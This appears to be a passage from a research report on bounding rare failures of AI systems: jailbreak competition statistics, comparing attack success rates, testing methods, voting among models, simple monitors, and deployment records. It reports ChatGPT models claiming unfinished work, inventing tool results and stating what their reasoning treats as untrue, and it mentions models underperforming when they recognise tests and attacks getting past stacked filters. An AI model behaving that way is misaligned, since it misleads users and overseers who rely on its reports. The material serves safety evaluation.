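| Scenarios in which a model failed after one selected attack | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
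| Scenarios in which a model failed within 10 selected attacks | Nearly 100% for most models |
| Scenarios in which a model failed at least once during the competition | 100% |

A developer could correctly quote 3.4% and a critic 100%, because the two figures cover different sets of attacks. The 3.4% includes attempts by beginners and ideas that were abandoned. The rates for selected attacks are based on methods that had already worked on some model, so they overestimate what a newcomer would achieve alone but are much closer to what an attacker with a collection of known methods can do.

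Attacks designed for one model often worked on others, especially if the original model was hard to break. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. Work on attacking one model therefore also helps people attack related models, and a new model can face effective attacks on its first day. The models tested were from early 2025, so the rates themselves may not hold for current ones.

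### Comparing attack success rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and they must measure those quantities accurately. To meet the first condition, researchers must state what counts as success, which set of harmful goals they sample from, and what attackers may know and what resources they may use.

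In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The older attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392 and counted as successful if the most promising answer was harmful. An attack that works 1% of the time on a given request has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The difference between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

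Chouldechova and colleagues also tried sending the same harmful request repeatedly. On one version of Llama 2, 50 repetitions at a high temperature produced at least one success for 83% of requests. In another study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but they suggest that much of the apparent effectiveness of some attacks comes from repetition.

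The second condition can fail because of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one set of ten supposedly forbidden political requests and found that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on these requests is weak evidence about safety.

Comparisons of attack success rates between models can also be wrong because of scoring errors. In one example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and a judge scores 80% of the answers correctly for both. The measured success rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more successes on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. A fair comparison requires the judge to make each type of mistake at the same rate on both models, not just to be equally accurate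 overall.

OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, when participants had already had weeks of practice, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate compared with other models. The campaigns against Anthropic's filters also used different questions and rewards, which is another reason not to rely on small differences between their results.

### Time to the first success

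A success rate reduces a whole search to one number, which is part of the problem. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) instead record how long it takes to break a model for the first time on each harmful task. Their automated attacker tries up to ten strategies per task, each with up to ten messages, and stops at the first success. If all ten strategies fail, the task counts as unbroken so far rather than safe.

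This is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. The discovery function is the share of tasks broken by at least one of the first s strategies. The hazard is the chance that the s-th strategy succeeds on a task that has survived all earlier ones. Talokar and colleagues also add up the discovery function over the ten strategies to get one score, which is higher when failures appear sooner.

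Suppose two agents both fail on 60% of tasks within ten strategies. The first fails on all of these at the first strategy, so its score is 10 × 0.6, or 6. The second fails on another 6% of tasks with each strategy, so its score is 0.06 + 0.12 + … + 0.60, or 3.3. A standard report would give both an attack success rate of 60%, but the second takes an attacker much more effort to break.

The hazard can also be used to check the constant-rate assumption. For the second agent, it rises from 6% at the first strategy to 13% at the tenth, because each strategy breaks the same number of new tasks while fewer remain unbroken. A bound that assumed a constant rate would be too low for later strategies. In other cases, such as the forecasts of repeated attempts, the hazard falls because the easiest tasks break first. Organisers of human campaigns could run the same check if they recorded how long each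 tester had worked, including testers who gave up.

Talokar and colleagues used 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each. One agent, based on Qwen3-Next, scored 35 out of 100 for completing harmful tasks after a single request. Its score rose to 68 with up to five strategies and 73 with up to ten. For a model that never failed in the search across all 176 versions, the upper bound on the share of tasks on which this attacker can make it fail would be 1.7% if the versions were independent, or 6.6% if the four wordings of a task always gave the same result.

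### Estimating the kinds of failure not yet seen

Testers can judge how many failures they missed by how often they find the same ones again. If they keep running into the same few problems, they have probably seen most of what their method can find. They have probably missed many more if nearly every failure is new.

The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. After n independent tests, with f1 kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once,

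chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure ≈ f1 / n

For example, if 10,000 tests reveal 30 kinds of failure, 12 of which appear only once, the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This is because any of the 10,000 tests could equally have come last. The last test would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test showed that kind, which is true of exactly 12 tests.

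I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing's wartime work on German codes. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught yet. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs for another program.

Böhme also used the estimate when no test had failed. He sorted all runs into kinds of behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the code. Any future failure would count as a new kind, so the chance of a failure can't exceed the chance of seeing a new kind. For a language model, the result depends heavily on how the tester defines a kind. If every differently worded answer is its own kind, almost every test produces a new one and the estimate is close to 100%. If there are only two kinds, "answered" and "refused", the estimate soon reaches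 zero.

If a million tests all show the same harmless behaviour, f1 = 0 and the estimate is zero, but the rule of three still allows a failure rate of 3 in a million. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n. For a million tests, this guarantees only that the typical error is below one in 1,000, which is too imprecise to support a claim of one in a million.

### What adaptive search does to the estimate

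The estimate assumes that the chance of each kind of failure stays the same throughout the test. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design. When an input triggers new behaviour, they generate more inputs like it, which raises the chance of finding nearby failures. Böhme calls this adaptive bias. In his experiments on six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing time in total, the estimates still became more accurate as testing continued.

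In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) treated the bias as more serious, because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search, and they developed new estimators to deal with it. If the chance per test of finding an error rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the early clean tests are very weak evidence about what the next test will find.

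Human attackers can also distort the count more simply, by repeating failures they have already found. Suppose testers reproduce each of the 12 kinds of failure that appeared once. No kind has now appeared exactly once, so the estimate drops from 0.12% to zero, although the testers have learned nothing about undiscovered failures. The 2025 competition paid partly for the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever worked. Applying the Good-Turing formula directly to such results would be misleading.

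### Deciding when to stop

A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derived an upper bound that, with 95% confidence, holds at every point in the test at once, so the developer can stop whenever they like.

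The method imagines a gambler who bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than some rate u. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + b · (u − N)

where b is the stake, between 0 and 1, and N is 1 if the test shows a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the true chance of a new kind is at least u, the money doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. If it does reach that amount, the developer can conclude that the chance has fallen below u.

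With b = 1 and t tests without a new failure, the money grows to (1 + u)^t, which reaches 20 when u is about 3/t, so the rule of three is a special case. But with b = 1 and u = 0.01, a single new failure would lose 99% of the money. Li and colleagues avoid this by averaging over many stakes and many starting points, since the first tests usually reveal many new failures.

They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, using a language model and a clustering program to sort the failures into 538 kinds. Because most kinds were rare, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind. A 10% chance is still very far from ultra-high reliability. When a cheap, imperfect scorer did most of the checking, the number of sessions that needed a reliable label fell to 896, but the total rose to 8,943.

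Li and colleagues can also correct for adaptive testing by reweighting, as in importance sampling. This works for a program that selects tasks by a written rule, but not for human attackers, whose choices have no known probabilities. The corrected bound applies only to a stated distribution of tasks in use, so it doesn't limit the failures an attacker can find outside that distribution.

### Whether a failed search can set an upper limit

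In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may still succeed with better prompts, additional training or better tools. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With a different set of tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

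Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for human misuse. In that case, a developer only has to worry about what attackers can get the model to do, so a failed search is informative if the testers are better at this than the attackers. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions without safety training, or by training the model to show a dangerous ability. Testers lose this advantage if attackers steal the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle be better than attackers, but that current evaluations don't achieve this, and that testers may never match the resources of a hostile state.

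One response is to measure how good the search is. If it reliably finds flaws that the organisers already know about, its failure to find any in a new system is some evidence that the system has no similar flaws. Kaur's measure of discrimination uses this idea, comparing how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. A developer could plant a different flaw in each of 20 copies of a model and give them to testers who don't know what to look for. If the testers found all 20, their miss rate for such flaws would be at most 14% with 95% confidence. A later search that found nothing would then reduce the odds of a similar flaw by a factor of at least seven.

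The campaigns against Anthropic's filters allow a rough version of this calculation using flaws that testers actually found. They found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the first of the later systems, and none in 198,000 queries to the final one. If the final system had been as weak as the first, they would have found about 1.1 on average, and none 32% of the time. Finding none cuts the odds that the final system is that weak, rather than free of such weakness, to about a third of what they were. This is useful evidence, but someone who started at even odds would still think there was a 24% chance that the final system was as weak as the first.

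The reply shows that failed searches can be informative. It doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can be made to do, because the known flaws are a biased sample. People either planted them or found them, and the flaws that matter most may be harder to find. A developer can justifiably claim that people with the testers' skill, tools and time would rarely find a failure. Extending that claim to experts with better tools requires separate evidence, as the attacks from outside the bounty programme showed.

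Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester brought out, or deliberately perform badly when it recognises a test. Additional training can sometimes reveal a hidden ability, but only if people can supply examples of the task. If no human has the ability, testers have no examples to train the model on and no known flaws to check the search against.

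## Combining a language model with other models or checks

If nobody can make one component reliable enough, or show that it is, an obvious idea is to combine several. Suppose three programs calculate the same output and the majority decides. The system then fails only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If each program fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, this has probability

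3p² − 2p³

Butler and Finelli calculated this for p = 10^-6 and got a system failure probability of about 3 × 10^-12 per execution, or about 10^-8 per hour for a system that runs once a second. An engineer could test each program 3 million times without a failure to show that it meets 10^-6, then claim a rate for the system that would take a trillion tests to show directly.

The whole saving comes from assuming that the programs fail independently. Without that assumption, the probability that the system fails in a given hour could be anywhere from zero, if no two programs ever fail together, to about 0.5%, if every failure of one program coincides with a failure of exactly one other.

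### Why coincident failures need their own test

A coincident failure occurs when two or more supposedly separate components fail on the same input. The system of three programs fails whenever any two of them fail together, so its failure rate is at least as high as the coincident failure rate of each pair. Claiming a failure rate of at most 10^-9 for the system therefore means claiming the same limit for each pair's coincident failures, and testing that directly takes as long as testing a single program to the same level.

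Butler and Finelli showed how a long test can mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 10^5 hours. If the programs fail independently, a given pair will fail together once in 10^10 hours. But suppose coincident failures really occur once in 10^7 hours. There is still about a 92% chance that none would occur in a 100-year test. An engineer who concluded that the programs were independent would claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

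Language models make such tests quicker but don't reduce the number of runs. If a system fails only when two models both fail, a tester can run the first model on random requests and give the second only the requests that the first got wrong. Suppose the first model fails once in 1,000 requests. To bound the pair's failure rate at one in a million, the second model has to handle about 3,000 of those failed requests without a mistake. That takes only about 3,000 runs of the second model, but collecting the failed requests takes about 3 million runs of the first.

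### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

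Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of these inputs eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs, and some of these shared faults were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first version failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. If the failures had been independent, the chance of even one overlap would have been only about 1%. The version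 by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They claimed that voting may help less than it would if programs failed independently, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli added that such experiments can disprove independence for programs that fail often enough to observe, but can never establish it for ultra-reliable programs, because their coincident failures would be too rare to observe.

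### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs written by programmers who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) summarises this explanation.

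Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two models fails on 10% of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each model then fails once in 1,000 inputs overall. Independence would mean that they fail together once in a million inputs. But even if their failures on hard inputs are independent of each other, the actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or once in 10,000. In general,

probability that both fail = pA · pB + covariance

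where pA and pB are the two failure rates, and the covariance measures how far inputs that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. In this example it contributes 99% of the total. If the inputs that are hard for one model were easy for the other, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than independent components.

A majority vote among three such models would reduce the failure rate from 10 in 10,000 to 2.8 in 10,000. Adding more voters would reduce it further, because each model usually gets a hard input right. But if each model failed on 60% of the hard inputs, a vote among three would fail on 65% of them, and a vote among very many would fail on nearly all. Voting makes errors more frequent on any input that most voters get wrong, as with the arithmetic mistakes that remained after repeated voting by a single model.

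### How often language models make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

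Voting still cut the average number of failures about threefold, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs, an improvement of more than a thousandfold. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. For a group chosen in advance, that result would support a bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but someone who picks a group because it passed has to test it again on new inputs.

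*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs written by a single model achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

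Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement, because two good models that rightly disagree with the key will usually choose the same option.

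The same researchers found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A tester who uses one language model to score another may therefore miss the failures that the two share.

Two models may share an error only because the question is hard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to account for difficulty by comparing two models' shared wrong answers with how often the remaining models agree on a wrong answer to the same question.

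*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on questions about Colombian law, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one. The paper concludes that no rule for combining the answers could find the right ones without outside information. The failure of a simple majority vote is not enough to show this, since other rules might do better.

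Language models also make correlated errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Researchers often express the correlation between the errors of judges on a panel as an effective number of independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. The earlier formula for repeated prompts gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that the panel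 did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

These numbers describe ordinary errors on fairly difficult tasks. Nobody can use them to calculate how often all the judges will miss the same one-in-a-million failure, because that depends on a few very hard cases rather than on the average correlation. So a low correlation on ordinary errors doesn't justify multiplying the judges' miss rates together.

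### Voting until enough checkers approve

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose a voting scheme that they say can make failures arbitrarily rare. One model writes an answer, and n copies of a checking model vote on it. If fewer than k of them approve, the first model writes a new answer and the vote starts again. Let b be the share of answers that are bad, and let Pg and Pb be the probabilities that a good and a bad answer receive enough approvals. The failure rate among released answers is

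b · Pb / (b · Pb + (1 − b) · Pg)

In Watts and Sokol's first experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model then gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. A single checker approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. With six checkers and three approvals required, about 11% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones would pass, so the formula gives a failure rate of about 15%. Watts and Sokol measured 15.6% in 1,000 released answers. They write that four approvals were required, but their predictions match their formula only for three, and requiring four would give a failure rate of about 4%.

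In the second experiment, an older model had to keep a password secret and revealed it 22% of the time. The voting scheme reduced this to 3.2%, above the predicted 2.2%.

According to the same formula, reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would take only 41 to 50 times the resources of an unchecked answer. The formula assumes that all bad answers have the same chance of approval. A more careful estimate, with a separate approval rate for each sampled answer, raises the figure to between 109 and 160 times.

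The checkers are copies of the same model with separate random draws, so once the answer is fixed, their votes are independent. But they all read the same answer, and a convincing wrong answer can persuade most of them. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially with cost if the answer with the highest approval rate is a good one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when there are so many possible answers.

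Suppose one answer in a million is wrong in a way that the checkers approve as often as a correct answer. Adding checkers won't filter out these answers, so the failure rate can't fall below about one in a million. A sample of 100 answers, the size used in the first experiment, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. The trillion figure is therefore an extrapolation from the mistakes that appeared in a small sample. Each experiment also used a single prompt, so the results don't bound the failure rate for other prompts.

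### A complex component and a simple limit

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small numbers without assuming that failures are independent. They pair a complex component with one so simple that it may have no faults, and either one can prevent the harm. An assessor estimates the usual failure rate for the complex component and the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one input.

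In the online shop, the simple component could be a short program between the language model and the payment system. It adds up a customer's refunds for an order and blocks any payment that would take the total above the amount paid. Suppose the model tries to overpay on 1 in 1,000 requests, and the assessor sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the limit contains a fault. An overpayment can go through only if the model fails and the limit is faulty, so its probability on the next request is at most

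10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6

The model's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that the limit is faulty because a fault in the limit is either present for every request or absent for all of them. If both numbers are known, learning that the model failed on a particular request doesn't make a fault in the limit any more likely. With two complex components, by contrast, one failure suggests a hard input and so makes a second failure more likely. The calculation also cautiously assumes that a faulty limit fails every time the model does. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* applies the same reasoning to programs that must meet deadlines.

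Over a million requests, there is a 99.9% chance that the limit is sound and blocks every overpayment, and a 0.1% chance that it is faulty and lets through up to about 1,000. The average is at most one overpayment per million requests, but that is not the shop's long-run failure rate, which is either zero or up to about one in 1,000.

The assessor needs good grounds for a doubt as small as 10^-3. Littlewood and Rushby considered values from 10^-2 to 10^-4 credible for simple, thoroughly verified software, but admitted that engineers had no experience of estimating such probabilities.

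### What the two components share

The model and the limit might also fail for the same reason. If both read the price from the same order record and the record is wrong, both will accept a refund that is too large. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of a common cause:

probability of failure ≤ C + pA · pB

pB is the probability that the simple component is imperfect. C also covers connections between the assessor's doubts about the two components. For example, someone who sees the model misapply the refund policy may begin to suspect that the limit's programmer misunderstood the policy too.

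British nuclear guidance recommends never claiming a probability below 10^-5 for common-cause failures. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through an example with this value and a failure probability of 10^-3 for each of two components. The total failure probability is 1.1 × 10^-5. About 90% of it comes from the common cause, so making either component more reliable would hardly help.

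A check also has to be able to act on what it detects. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving fuel between tanks couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby call this essentially a common-cause failure. The shop would have a similar problem if the model could also issue refunds through a second payment tool that the limit doesn't cover.

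Checks can also cause failures by blocking legitimate actions. The shop's model originally overpaid on about 11 in a million requests. If the limit wrongly blocked 1 in 10,000 proper refunds, and most requests ended in a refund, it would block about nine proper refunds for every overpayment.

### When someone attacks the model

An attacker who has found a reliable way to make the model overpay raises its failure rate, pA, to 1. The bound then becomes C + pB:

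| Situation | pA | pB | C | Bound on the probability of an overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, no common cause | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 0 | 10^-6 |
| Ordinary use with a common cause | 10^-3 | 10^-3 | 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| Attack with a common cause | 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-5 | About 10^-3 |

The claim now depends only on the limit, so testing the model adds no support for the claim. The doubt of 10^-3 about the limit stays the same under attack, because it already covers a fault on any input, however rare. But an attacker who finds a fault in the limit can use it on every order. C may also rise, for example if the attacker can get the model to change the order record that the limit relies on.

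Using a second language model as the check would provide much weaker protection. The second model is too complex to be plausibly perfect, so the assessor can only estimate its failure rate. An attacker will also search for an input that gets past both models, and attackers have already found inputs that get past both of Anthropic's filters, which run in sequence. Multiplying the two models' failure rates in ordinary use does not show how often such a search succeeds.

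Even a perfect limit protects only against harms it can detect. The refund program would stop an overpayment, but it would allow a full refund to a customer who falsely claimed a parcel never arrived, and it wouldn't detect the model revealing another customer's address. The shop can limit some of this damage without detecting it. If the payment system never pays out more than $5,000 in refunds a day, fraudulent refunds can't cost the shop more than that, whatever an attacker gets the model to do.

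A check on payments works because a program can easily add them up. No equally simple rule can tell whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. A filter that can judge this has to be a complex model itself, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it checks.

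## Evidence from systems in use

Users of a released language model send it far more requests than any test could include. A service with a billion requests a day handles 3 million of them, the size of a large test, in a little over four minutes. These requests come from the real operational profile, so nobody has to argue that invented prompts resemble real ones. But nobody checks most of the answers, which limits what the record can show.

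### Miles driven by self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) contains the best-known calculation of this kind, which estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing a rate no higher than this with 95% confidence takes 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

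Showing that a car is safer than a human driver takes far more miles if it is only slightly safer, because some deaths will occur. If the car's true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has now driven almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the company adds about 50 million miles a quarter. If there had been no deaths over the 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles.

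At least one person has died, however. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car hit and killed the rider. Whether this is a failure depends on the stated requirement, but the national rate includes every death, whoever caused it. If this death counts and there were no others, the bound rises to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. At the current pace, reaching 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

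The comparison is also inexact, because Waymo's figures cover only city streets while the national rate covers all roads. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Crashes with injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo's cars have 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to show a reduction as small as 20%. The US insurers' research institute, the IIHS, studied 50 million of Waymo's miles separately and found 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, it found 4% more crashes of all kinds than for human drivers, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee a good one in every city.

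A system's record of use applies to the version that was running at the time, so miles a car drove before a software update count toward the new version's record only if someone can justify including them.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also takes into account only a car's mileage, as a researcher objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list. The researcher's team instead asked how much safe driving adds to the confidence that developers could justify beforehand. They found that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that how confident someone can be after safe driving still depends heavily on how confident they were before it.

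### Failures that nobody reports

People rarely fail to report road deaths, but they often don't report smaller accidents. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries go unreported. Waymo has to report all its collisions, so it applies a 32% correction to the human injury figures before comparing them with its own. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the president of the IIHS warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

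Suppose a product fails with probability p per use, and someone detects a share d of its failures. Each use then produces a detected failure with probability p·d. By the rule of three, n independent uses without a detected failure show that p·d is at most about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

upper bound = 3 / (n · d)

The table shows this for a billion uses without a detected failure.

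| Share of failures detected | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in a billion |
| 1% | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.01% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3 in 1,000 |

If nobody knows d, a clean record puts no bound on the failure rate, because the product could fail every time without its users noticing.

The formula for a scorer that misses failures in a test also applies here, but a scorer looks at every output. In ordinary use, a failure is recorded only if a user notices and reports it and the company recognises that the report describes a failure. If a fifth of users notice a failure, a tenth of those report it, and staff recognise half of the reports, then d, the share of failures recorded, is 1%.

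The share of failures that are detected, d, also differs between kinds of failure. A customer who gets too small a refund from the online shop will probably complain, while one who gets too much may say nothing. But the shop can detect nearly all overpayments by comparing refunds with payments in its accounts. Nobody has an equivalent record for a wrong summary of a contract, and a user who gets help with a crime has good reason not to report it. To get one bound for all its failures, the shop has to use the lowest d of any kind, because all the undetected failures could be of that kind.

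A company can set d itself by checking a random sample. If it picks 1% of a billion requests and a perfect scorer finds no failures, the bound is 3 in 10 million, as in the second row. The unchecked 99% does not tighten this bound. Users have already paid for the answers, so the company pays only for scoring. At the earlier price of about two-thirds of a cent per automatic verdict, checking 10 million answers costs about $65,000.

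A random sample can also provide an estimate of d, the share of failures that users report. Suppose the sample contains 50 failures and users had reported one of them. The best estimate of d is 2%, but the 95% interval extends down to 0.05%, and using that lower figure makes the bound 40 times weaker.

### Unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has published measurements from a random sample of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They used GPT-5 to check the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour.

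The researchers also tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show each behaviour by replaying conversations that users had held with the previous model, GPT-5.2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.4 write the next answer. The forecast for each behaviour was the share of these new answers that showed it. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 answers.

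| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claims to have finished work it hasn't done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Misstates or invents the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
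| Helps with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The 20 measured rates for GPT-5.4 add up to about 1.4%, though the share of answers affected is smaller if some answers showed several behaviours. These rates are far too high for ultra-high reliability, and they are high enough to measure well. Even at 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 answers contains about 26 cases. The scorer's accuracy may matter more than the sample size, since wrongly flagging only 2 in 100,000 good answers would account for more than half of those cases.

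The rates also describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample left out business customers, programmers who use the models through their own software, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were especially accurate about the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations predicted the direction in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7.

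The simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 was harder to beat. The replayed conversations were closer to the truth for 11 of the 20 behaviours and further from it for 9, and by the study's main statistical measure they did no better overall. They did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change.

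The worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model received the same user messages as in real use, any remaining difference came from the replay itself. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference in how the software generated the answers, which they have since fixed. Without the replay problems, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

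OpenAI's shorter account calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, meaning recorded in advance. According to the full paper, which is more precise, the team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones six weeks later, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the forecasts they were comparing against, and the corrections made their own method look less impressive.

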